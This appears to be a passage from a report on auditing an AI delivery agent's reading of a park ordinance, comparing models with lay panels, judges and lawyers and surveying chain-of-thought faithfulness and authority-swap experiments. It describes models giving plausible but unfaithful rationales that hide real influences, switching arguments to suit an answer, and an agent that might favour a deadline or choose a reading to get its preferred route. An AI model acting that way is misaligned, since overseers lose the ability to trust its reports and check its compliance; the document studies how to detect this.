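| Weeks of waiting for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 | 79% |
| Days of detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 | 94% |
| Months that a non-compete agreement can last | 6 | 12 | 78% |
| Percent of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 | 5 | 17% |

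Patel and colleagues see a lean towards governments and companies in the models' answers. They also found that the answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were male, white, at least 45 or college-educated.

Some of this lean may reflect knowledge of the law. Federal law generally gives the US government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order, which matches the models' median. Most models' answers also gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should provide before entering, a period several states have adopted. An agent can therefore disagree with a lay panel because its answer follows a statute the panel does not know. Before counting such an answer as a misreading, the auditor should check whether the law already sets a number.

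The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The spread differed significantly between the two groups on 20 of the 25 questions, and was usually narrower among the models. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, the typical person's answer was $75 from the human median, while at least half of the models' answers were identical.

Because their answers have a narrow spread, models are a poor guide to how divided the public is. If 55 percent of residents think the ordinance forbids the robot, a model might answer "forbidden" a hundred times out of a hundred. It would match the majority but hide the near-even split, which is the overseer's reason to have the agent take the road or ask a lawyer. Purushothama and colleagues note an earlier finding that InstructGPT, an older model, predicted more consensus on the insurance disputes than people showed, although giving it a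 few examples reduced the problem.

Models are better at reproducing which facts sway people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) used models to repeat three published experiments on lay judgment, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models' judgments of negligence, like those of the human subjects, depended more on whether conduct was customary than on its costs and benefits. The models also rated hidden fees as unfair but predicted that courts would enforce them. An auditor might use a model to find out which details of the park case are likely to matter to residents, then vary those details in a real survey.

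### Whether a model can replace the lay panel

Lawyers and linguists disagree about whether judges should treat a model's answers as evidence of ordinary meaning. An auditor faces a similar question, because asking a model would be quicker than surveying people.

The argument for using models starts with the weakness of the usual alternative, a judge's own intuition. In *Generative Interpretation* (2023), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman discuss false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own interpretation. Researchers who gave contract questions to laypeople and judges found the bias in both groups. A single auditor who finds it obvious that the robot is a vehicle could make the same mistake.

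Judge Kevin Newsom, who consulted ChatGPT when dictionaries did not settle the trampoline question, thinks models may show how people use a word. But he does not want judges to ask ChatGPT "for the answer to the question presented in the case", according to Harvard Law School's account of a panel discussion. On this view, a model could help with what "vehicle" usually means but should not decide whether the ordinance covers the robot.

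In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to asking a chatbot even the more general question. They argue that the training text is not a natural sample of everyday language, and that companies do not optimize chatbots to describe everyday language correctly. They also doubt that a chatbot can accurately summarize its own training data. Purushothama and colleagues add that a model's answer about a word probably draws on writing about language, such as dictionary entries and forum debates, rather than on how people use the word. If so, asking a model about "vehicle" may be closer to consulting a dictionary than to polling residents, and Tobia's results suggest that those two methods produce different answers.

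Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein go further in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) and reject four common reasons for trusting models with interpretation: the size of the training data, measurements of the models' output, the persuasiveness of that output, and the supposed predictability of algorithms. They also think a legal interpretation needs legitimacy, which fluent text does not supply.

The objection about legitimacy has less force in an audit than in a courtroom. A judge can decline to consult a model, but an AI agent has to interpret the ordinance before it moves the robot, and the auditor is only checking the result. The objection about measurement matters more. If the auditor checks one model's reading by asking another model, rather than residents, what the public thinks, the two models may share a mistake.

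*Generative Gap Filling* responds to critics that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so lawyers can choose when to rely on the model. An auditor could test this by polling residents on, say, 60 questions about local ordinances, showing the model 20 of the results as examples, and having it predict the split on the other 40. If the predictions are close, the auditor can use the model to screen similar questions. The auditor should repeat the test when the developer updates the model. Carissa Chen, who spoke at the Harvard panel, sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 commercial models and concluded that their answers to the same question change over time.

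Chen and Waldon et al. both see narrower uses for models. Chen suggests that when many models agree across prompts and test conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the case may also be clear to people. Waldon et al. would use a model as a debating partner to find arguments a judge has overlooked. An auditor can do the same when designing the survey, for example to discover that residents need to see the exemption for baby carriages.

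### Federal judges and GPT-5

Judges are the obvious comparison when the standard is a predicted ruling. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving, and a court put her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps such damages at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which does not cap them.

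The experiment had eight versions, which varied the state where the court sat, where the accident happened, and which of the two people was more sympathetic. In half of them the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived.

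GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason before answering.

Dislike of the cap might explain the judges' choices, but sympathy for one side does not. The judges applied Kansas law in 31 percent of cases, although it was correct in 46 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, which gives judges more room to avoid a result that seems unjust.

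Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota law required the answer the experimenters treated as correct, so some of the judges' "errors" may be legitimate uses of discretion. The 200 runs also come from one model deciding eight versions of one dispute, with all the legal materials supplied. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can find and apply a doctrine in a long file, but is little evidence of how it would interpret a word like "vehicle" when no court has defined it.

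The results also show that following the doctrine and predicting the judge are different tasks. In one South Dakota version, the accident happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas, and the injured woman was the sympathetic one. GPT-5 always applied the Kansas cap, as the doctrine seemed to require, but only 18 percent of the judges did. Each version had a small number of judges, but if those in this one were typical, an agent that expected a court to apply the cap would usually be wrong.

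Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI*, found a similar gap between GPT-4o and judges in a war crimes appeal, and also tested law students. In one version, the precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, as did 91 percent of the students and 40 percent of the judges. Only 31 judges took part in the whole experiment, and the precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could properly decline to follow it.

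Posner and Saran do not assume that the models were better judges. Some legal scholars think that judges keep the law workable and publicly acceptable by departing from it when it leads to bad results. That is a serious argument about courts, but it is weaker for delivery agents, because nobody has given a grocery company's software the authority to depart from the parks ordinance, and people can appeal a judge's decision to a higher court. An overseer can reasonably want an agent to be more literal than the judges in these experiments, as long as the agent asks a person when the literal reading would produce an absurd result.

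### How often two lawyers agree

Most overseers will have to rely on a few lawyers instead of 61 judges. Those lawyers will not always agree with each other, which limits how closely overseers can require the agent to match them.

Suppose two lawyers independently review 100 of the agent's trips and agree on 80 of them. This sounds high, but part of it is due to chance. If each lawyer answers "prohibited" 70 percent of the time, two people who picked answers at random in those proportions would agree on

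0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the trips. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the lawyers achieved. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The lawyers' 80 percent agreement was about halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. If each of them had answered "prohibited" 90 percent of the time, chance alone would have produced 82 percent agreement, and their 80 percent would have given a kappa slightly below zero. An auditor who reports only raw agreement can therefore make two lawyers look consistent just because nearly all the trips were of the same kind.

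Now suppose that every trip has one best reading, and that each lawyer independently finds it with probability *a*. With two possible answers, the lawyers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.80,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.89. An agent that always found the best reading would therefore agree with either lawyer on only about 89 percent of trips. If the overseer demanded 95 percent agreement with one lawyer, a perfect agent would probably fail, and an agent that had learned that lawyer's quirks would pass.

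Adding lawyers raises the limit, since under the same assumptions the majority of three lawyers would be right about 96 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if the lawyers share mistakes, as people who went to the same law schools and read the same treatises might. Before testing the agent, the overseer should have at least two lawyers label a sample separately, and should publish their kappa. The trips they disagree on also show where the law is unclear to experts.

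A recent test of a Canadian compliance agent shows that one set of labels can support only limited conclusions. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores French-language texts for compliance with thirteen legal instruments, including Quebec's privacy law and the Paris Agreement. The agent correctly classified all fifteen test items, which were short statements by fictional governments. Five complied with the law and ten did not.

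For a perfect score on *n* cases, the lower end of the 95 percent interval they used simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). With fifteen cases it is 0.80, so the agent's true accuracy on statements like these could be as low as 80 percent. An overseer who wanted a lower end of 95 percent would need the agent to get a perfect score on 73 cases.

More cases of the same sort would not help much with hard questions. One of the statements announced a total embargo on medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians. The compliant statements were all positive, and several named the instruments they complied with. Every score the agent gave was either at least 0.88 or at most 0.05, so the test contained no borderline case like the robot at the park gate. A language model had written the statements, and the researchers labeled them without an independent annotator, so they could not report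 a kappa.

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge these limits and claim only that their system works as designed on the cases they tried. A small expert check can support that claim, because it would catch an agent that flags everything or cannot recognize a flagrant violation. To learn more from fifteen cases, an overseer should choose borderline ones and have several lawyers label them.

Doubts about labels matter more as models improve. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranking of October 13, the three best models scored between 88.3 and 88.6 percent. Some of their answers that were marked wrong may be defensible.

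Strong models can also apply a label more strictly than lawyers intended. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* compares models at classifying clauses in employment contracts. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more reasoning effort lowered scores. The stronger models understood the task but read ambiguous legal terms too broadly. An agent that does this might flag a possible violation in every delivery. Only a lawyer can tell the auditor whether such a violation is a real problem or something no court would care about.

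### When residents and lawyers disagree

Suppose 65 percent of residents would let the robot into the park, while four of five lawyers say the ordinance forbids it. The lawyers may have read legal material that the residents had not. The auditor can test this by showing a random half of the residents the exemption for baby carriages and the ruling on scooters. If most of that half would ban the robot, the panels disagreed because they had read different material, not because they understood the ordinance's words differently.

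Some disagreement would probably remain because the groups read rules differently. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed people in 15 countries and found that most relied more on a rule's wording than on its purpose. Legal experts favored the wording more strongly than laypeople did, because they were more willing to set aside their moral view of what someone had done. Residents might therefore be more lenient towards a robot carrying insulin than towards one carrying beer, while the lawyers would treat both alike. The auditor should vary the cargo and the company in the survey to measure this.

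This finding seems to conflict with the experiments with federal judges, who were less literal than students and language models. The tasks may explain the difference. Hannikainen and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, while the federal judges had to decide what would happen to an injured woman or a convicted man, and many of them seem to have cared about the result.

The overseer's standard determines which panel's answer to use, but the other panel's answer is still useful. If the standard is a predicted ruling, the robot follows the lawyers' reading and takes the road. The city can then learn from the residents' answer that many people misunderstand its ordinance. If the residents are stricter than the lawyers, the trip may be lawful but will probably bring complaints, so the company may prefer the road anyway.

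The standard also determines whether the agent could do better than the people checking it. The agent cannot be right about ordinary meaning when the whole public is wrong. At most, it could estimate the public's view more accurately than a survey of 30 people. Lawyers, however, can all be mistaken about a statute, for instance by overlooking an amendment. When the agent disagrees with every lawyer on the panel, the auditor should therefore check the agent's sources before marking its reading wrong.

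### Reviewers who defer to a fluent rationale

All these comparisons assume that people form their own view. A lawyer who reads the agent's log entry first may find it convincing and approve the verdict without working through the ordinance. The risk is considerable because models argue well for either side, as the contradictory answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study showed.

A thorough rationale is also weak evidence that the verdict is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports a test of GPT 5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A prompt written with expert help produced more comprehensive reasoning but no more accurate predictions of the outcome. Human graders were stricter than models that graded the same answers, so an overseer who has another model review rationales will probably get a more generous assessment than a person would give.

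The simplest safeguard is to have reviewers record their own verdicts before they see the agent's. They can then read the rationale and change their minds, and the auditor can see how often they do. Learning of the scooter ruling is a good reason to switch, but a reviewer who switches whenever the agent disagrees adds nothing to the audit.

The auditor can also measure deference directly. Suppose the agent writes one rationale for letting the robot through and an equally polished one for keeping it out. The auditor randomly divides reviewers into two groups, shows each group one of the rationales, and asks whether its verdict is correct. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second say yes. Because the groups are random and the figures add up to 135 percent, at least 35 percent of reviewers would have endorsed whichever rationale they read, apart from sampling error.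 The auditor should not count those endorsements as independent support for the agent's reading.

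## Experiments that change the rule and watch the verdict

A reviewer may find the agent's rationale convincing even if the agent reached its verdict some other way. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision.

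An auditor can measure an explanation's plausibility by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge its faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Checking verdicts against an answer key doesn't help either, since a model can accurately explain how it reached a wrong verdict. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the most dangerous kind. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime and a sensible explanation for it might rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

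To test faithfulness, the auditor changes the rule the agent gave as its reason and checks whether the decision changes too. If the agent keeps the robot out of the park because the ordinance forbids vehicles, it should let the robot in when the auditor substitutes an ordinance that forbids only amplified music. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. This test can refute the agent's explanation, because the agent might still keep the robot out under the music ordinance.

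Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions for a faithful explanation. Applied to the park, they are:

- Causal relevance: each stated step affects the verdict. If the auditor reverses the sentence about baby carriages and the verdict never changes, that sentence was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the verdict depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as a deadline.
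- Completeness: the explanation includes every important cause of the verdict.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of logic and law. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, so they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is. An auditor should therefore report how often the agent's verdict follows the rule, since a single failure proves little about the agent's other decisions.

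### Early experiments on chains of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Researchers often treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that the central claims of 21.7 percent depended on the text being a faithful record of the model's reasoning. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did.

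Barez and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

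Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the model's chain of thought itself. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, then checked whether the model's answer changed. In one algebra problem, 24 percent of television owners had at least four televisions. When the researchers changed this figure to 20 percent in the model's reasoning, the model carried the error through and chose a different answer.

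Cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on written steps when it could not solve the problem without them. The science questions were easy enough to answer directly, so the written reasoning mostly did not affect the answers. On an easy legal question, an agent could likewise write a careful analysis of an ordinance after deciding how to apply it.

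Newer models also leave influences out of their reasoning. Barez and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning such a suggestion, because the steps the model wrote may also have influenced the answer. Such an omission would still matter to an audit if the missing influence were the delivery deadline.

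### Experiments on newer models

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "no" to both is a contradiction. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

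GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5 percent, compared with 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, arguing that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually dropped that argument and claimed that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. An agent that reads "vehicle" one way for its own robot and another way for a competitor's could switch arguments in the same way.

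Arcuschin and colleagues point out that low rates on this test are necessary for faithfulness but do not establish it. A model can answer both questions consistently and still write reasons that had no effect on its answers.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested structured records, which resemble an agent's log more closely than free-form reasoning does. In one task, a model marked a chemistry answer against a checklist of true-or-false items and then gave a total score. The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the score again. Because the checklist determines the score, they knew exactly what score a faithful model should give.

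The researchers ran 12 open-weight models on four tasks of this kind. They measured how often a model's answer matched its checklist or other record, and how often it still matched after they edited that record. On three of the tasks, the share of cases that matched both times was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share that matched before the edit. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did especially badly when it traced the steps of a computer program. Its answers matched its own trace 74 percent of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16 percent of the time. It seems to have worked out the answer from the program instead of the edited trace.

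The models also followed edits that introduced mistakes more often than edits that corrected them. So a lawyer who corrects the agent's recorded reading of a rule can't assume that the agent will correct its route.

When a separate program worked out the final answer from the model's record, the gap fell below 3 percentage points in most setups. A delivery company could use the same design. The agent would record whether the ordinance covers the robot, and a simple program would block the park route if the recorded answer was yes. The recorded reading would then determine the route, although the agent could still choose a reading to get the route it wanted.

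In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed flawed arguments at the start of the reasoning of 12 open models on 7,186 problems. To pass, a model had to change its reasoning or answer in response and justify any change of position along the way. The models failed in 49.7 percent of cases. They did best on legal questions, passing 70 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent on writing code. Individual models' scores on legal questions ranged from 40 to 91 percent.

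Han and colleagues suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can follow the planted one without contradicting itself. A high score means that the stated reasoning influences the verdict, but also that a bad legal argument can mislead the model.

A model's answer can also stay the same even when the edit affected its reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, faulty steps and random text into the reasoning of nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". An auditor should therefore check whether the model corrects the planted error in the text after the edit before concluding that the edit had no effect.

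Training may also affect faithfulness. Han and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One model passed 60 percent of cases before the training and 46 percent after it, and the other dropped from 61 to 51 percent. Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks.

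Outside auditors can't easily repeat these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies' systems make it hard to edit a model's reasoning. But anyone who can send a model a question can change the legal rule in the question.

### Swapping the legal authority

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Its main experiment, an authority swap, keeps the facts of a case, replaces the legal rule the model has to apply, and checks whether the verdict changes.

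They illustrate it with a detainee whose private medical correspondence prison staff read without consent. The experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model the facts and ask whether the prison violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The model must name the authority it relies on, reason step by step and end with a verdict.
2. Give it the same facts, but ask about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.
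3. Check whether the reasoning names the article in the question.
4. Compare the two verdicts.

A model that applies the articles should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds violations of both, it may be reacting to the prison's bad behavior and citing whichever article the question mentions.

Sadhu and colleagues used four datasets, with 30 cases for each model and each pair of authorities. They ran most of the models on all four datasets.

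| Dataset | The model's task | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Decide whether a state violated an article of the Convention | The article | 31–66% |
| SCOTUS | Decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a legal subject area | The subject area | 30–77% |
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a confidentiality agreement contains an obligation | The obligation | 43–50% |
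| CaseHOLD | Choose which of five holdings belongs in a court's opinion | The name of the cited case | 0–22% |

The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of their outputs, partly because the instructions required every model to name one. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a named authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. An auditor therefore learns little from finding "Article 8" in a log entry, since a model will put it there whether or not it affects the verdict.

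Neither a larger model nor legal training closed the gap. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 40 percent of its verdicts on the human rights cases, within the range of the smaller models, and 77 percent on the Supreme Court opinions, the highest rate in the study. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general models, although the researchers had to reconstruct it from incomplete public files.

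Text that someone has planted in a case file can also sway a model's verdict, whichever authority the model names.

### Reading the verdict as it forms

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when each model settled on its verdict. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The model normally turns its final hidden state into a probability for every possible next word. A technique called the logit lens applies that last step at other points to see which word the model favors there. For the end of sentence *t*, the formula is

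*P*ₜ = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*ₜ)),

where *h*ₜ is the hidden state, LN rescales it, *W* turns it into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

On the contract and Supreme Court tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" at the end of each sentence. They counted a verdict as clear only if its score was at least 1.5 times the alternative's. The human rights verdicts were phrases instead of single words, so the researchers sorted the 200 most likely next words by whether they suggested a violation. A model "committed" at the earliest sentence from which the decoded verdict stayed the same to the end. If a six-sentence answer decodes as no, no, yes, yes, yes, yes, the model committed at the third sentence.

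No model committed before it first named the authority, but the researchers acknowledge that this could simply reflect how they took the measurements. The models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the researchers took their first reading at the end of that sentence.

After committing to a verdict, the models often didn't mention the authority again. On the Article 8 cases, the smaller models named it again between 20 and 70 percent of the time. This is also weak evidence, because a model can apply an article without repeating its name. The decoding shows roughly when a verdict stabilized, but the swap is better evidence of what caused it.

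### Noise and the right answers

Some verdicts would change even if the auditor only reworded the question. Sadhu and colleagues measured this on the Article 8 cases by rewording the question while keeping the article and facts the same. They also replaced Article 8 with a placeholder that had no legal standing. In a further test, they used only cases where the correct answers for Articles 8 and 3 differed. The table shows the results for five models, in percent.

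| Model | Correct on Article 8 | Changed when the article changed | Changed when reworded | Changed with placeholder | Changed when correct answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 33 | 14 | 43 | 48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 31 | 14 | 52 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 59 | 23 | 46 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48 | 41 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 37 | 17 | 10 | 43 |

Rewording changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts, and changing the article had a larger effect on every model. The models therefore respond to the article to some extent.

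The placeholder results are harder to interpret. Sadhu and colleagues use them to estimate how unstable the verdicts are under any change to the prompt. But nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist, so a careful model should find no violation. Since Article 8 was violated in half of the original cases, a model that did this would change about half its verdicts. By this standard, the two Qwen models behaved sensibly, while Gemma largely kept its verdicts even without a real article to apply.

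The last column is the most informative, because a model that applied both articles correctly would change its verdict in all of those cases. None of the five models did so in more than 53 percent of them. The corresponding ranges were 33 to 67 percent for the Supreme Court opinions and 50 to 67 percent for the contracts, although each contract figure is based on 12 cases or fewer.

The headline figures in the first table have no such clear target. In the contract study, the correct answers differed in 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed 40 percent of its verdicts. The models changed 43 to 50 percent, which is slightly more, even though those rates are low compared with their naming rates.

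CaseHOLD has the opposite problem. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text and all five possible holdings unchanged. As they acknowledge, the excerpt often contains enough information to identify the holding without the name, so a good lawyer would probably give the same answer both times. The lowest rates of changed answers in the study may therefore indicate the best performance, and CaseHOLD works better as an invariance test than as evidence that models ignore precedent.

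The swaps in the other datasets change the question as well as the authority. A model can get the detainee's case right by distinguishing privacy from torture, without applying the courts' interpretation of "private life". The Supreme Court task tests rule application even less, because the model only has to identify the subject of an opinion.

### Mistakes or indifference to the rule

When a verdict stays the same although it should change, the model may have ignored the rule or misapplied it. These two causes are hard to tell apart, as a calculation that is not in the study shows.

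Suppose the correct answers under the two rules differ. A model applies each rule and is right with probability *a* each time, and its mistakes under one rule are independent of its mistakes under the other. Its verdict changes if it is right both times or wrong both times, so the flip rate is

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If *a* is 0.7, the flip rate is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so this model's verdict stays the same in 42 percent of cases even though it always consults the rule. If *a* is 0.5, the flip rate is 50 percent, so a model that answers at random would have about the same flip rate as several of the models in the study.

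Now compare a second model that ignores the rule in 42 percent of cases and applies it perfectly in the rest. Out of 100 cases, the two would produce these results:

| Result | Always applies the rule, 70% accurate | Ignores the rule in 42 cases, otherwise perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes, both right | 49 | 58 |
| Verdict changes, both wrong | 9 | 0 |
| Verdict stays the same | 42 | 42 |
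| Flip rate | 58% | 58% |

The flip rates are identical, so a moderate flip rate alone cannot show whether a model is making errors or ignoring the rule. Cases where both verdicts are wrong can help, because the second model never produces them.

The same approach works when the two correct answers are the same. A model that applies the rule with accuracy *a* then changes its verdict if it makes exactly one mistake, which happens with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*).

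Three of the models in the contract study were each 77 percent accurate. If they always applied the clause in the question, they should have changed about 64 percent of their verdicts when the correct answers differed and 36 percent when they did not. Each changed 8 of 12 verdicts (67 percent) when the correct answers differed and 5 of 18 (28 percent) when they did not. These models could therefore have been applying the clauses but making ordinary mistakes.

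The human rights cases fit this explanation less well. Qwen3-8B was 89 percent accurate on Article 8, which would give a flip rate of about 80 percent, but it changed its verdict in only 48 percent of the cases where the correct answers differed. If it was equally accurate on Article 8 in those cases, it would have been right on Article 3 only about 48 percent of the time. It may have applied Article 3 badly, or it may have reacted to the facts and ignored the article. It is unclear which, because Sadhu and colleagues give one accuracy figure per model, and that figure appears to cover only Article 8.

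The calculation also depends on mistakes being independent. If confusing facts lead a model to the wrong verdict under both articles, its verdict will change more often than the formula predicts.

### A test that could separate them

A better study would use more cases, because the 59 percent flip rate for Llama-3.1-8B has a 95 percent confidence interval from 41 to 76 percent. An auditor who wants a margin of error of 5 points needs about 385 independent pairs when the flip rate is near 50 percent. The auditor should choose pairs whose two correct answers differ, report accuracy separately for each rule, and count how often both verdicts are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. Repeating each question several times would show how much of the change is noise.

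The swap should also change as little as possible. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a cleaner design. Models answered questions using either the law in force at the relevant time or the current, amended text. The researchers labeled 759 questions by whether the amendment had changed the deciding rule or only its wording. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the rule had changed. Judging from the overall figures, the score barely fell where only the wording had changed.

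This is some evidence that models' answers depend on the legal text they are given, even when the change is small. Rule changes with less than the median amount of new text still lowered scores by 0.21 points. But this result is an average, so it doesn't show how often a particular verdict followed the rule.

Current commercial models may also follow the rule more closely than the models Sadhu and colleagues used. When Posner and Saran varied the legal test in their car accident experiment, GPT-5 followed the test it was given in every run. But that experiment covered only one dispute, and nobody has published results from the same authority swap on the strongest models of late 2026.

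Even a large swap study would leave some doubt about what happens inside the model. Decoding the model's hidden states does not resolve that doubt because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, decoding reveals only correlations. A hidden state may contain the word "vehicle" without affecting the verdict. Activation patching is a stronger test. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a prompt, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

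Suppose one version of the ordinance defines "vehicle" to include the robot and another excludes it. The researcher could run the model on both versions and copy the hidden states for the definition from the first run into the second. If the verdict switches from "allowed" to "banned", the rule influences the verdict through those states. Sadhu and colleagues recommend an experiment of this kind but did not run one.

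Patching may find only part of that influence. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used patching to trace how a suggestion in the prompt affected two small models. Copying the hidden states at the most promising places reproduced 16.2 percent of the effect in one model and 19.3 percent in the other. A weak patching result therefore doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, because the rule may have acted through other parts of the network.

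Tools that only read hidden states seem less useful for this purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Three tools for interpreting hidden states did not improve its predictions. The researchers found the correct answers by making the edits and sampling 30 responses to each version. In one case, a model misread code in 26 of 30 responses, and renaming two parameters reduced this to 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2, so an overseer can afford to run such experiments on many of an agent's decisions.

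### Swapping the park ordinance

An auditor could test the delivery agent with several versions of the ordinance. The original text is ambiguous about the robot, so the auditor adds definitions that make the correct answer clear.

| Version | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| A. "Vehicle" means any wheeled device that carries people or goods | Keep the robot out |
| B. "Vehicle" means a device in which a person rides | Let it in |
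| C. Version A in different words | Keep it out |
| D. Version A with a new section number | Keep it out |
| E. The ordinance forbids only amplified music | Let it in |

Comparing A with B is the main test. The subject, the facts and most of the text stay the same, so the agent has to use the definition to get both answers right. Comparing A with C and D measures how often irrelevant changes alter the verdict. Version E, which resembles the swap from Article 8 to Article 3, is easier than version B because an agent can pass just by noticing that the rule is about music.

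The auditor should write similar pairs for other ordinances and other objects. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a faithfulness test involves choosing which comparisons to make, which responses count in the explanation's favor and how to combine the results. The overseer should make those choices before running the agent.

Suppose the agent gets both verdicts right in 340 of 400 pairs, both wrong in 4, and gives the same verdict twice in the other 56. Its flip rate is 86 percent. If it is about equally accurate under both versions, its accuracy is 92 percent, and independent mistakes would produce roughly 59 pairs with unchanged verdicts and 3 with both wrong. The agent's results are close to this, so the auditor has little reason to suspect that it ignores the definition. But if the agent admitted the robot in nearly all of those 56 pairs, the auditor should look for something that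 favors the park route.

To test whether the deadline influences the agent, the auditor can run versions A and B with an on-time order and again with a late one. If the agent follows the definition when the order is on time but lets the robot in under both versions when it is late, it is putting the deadline ahead of the ordinance.

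## Watching whether the agent acts on its reading

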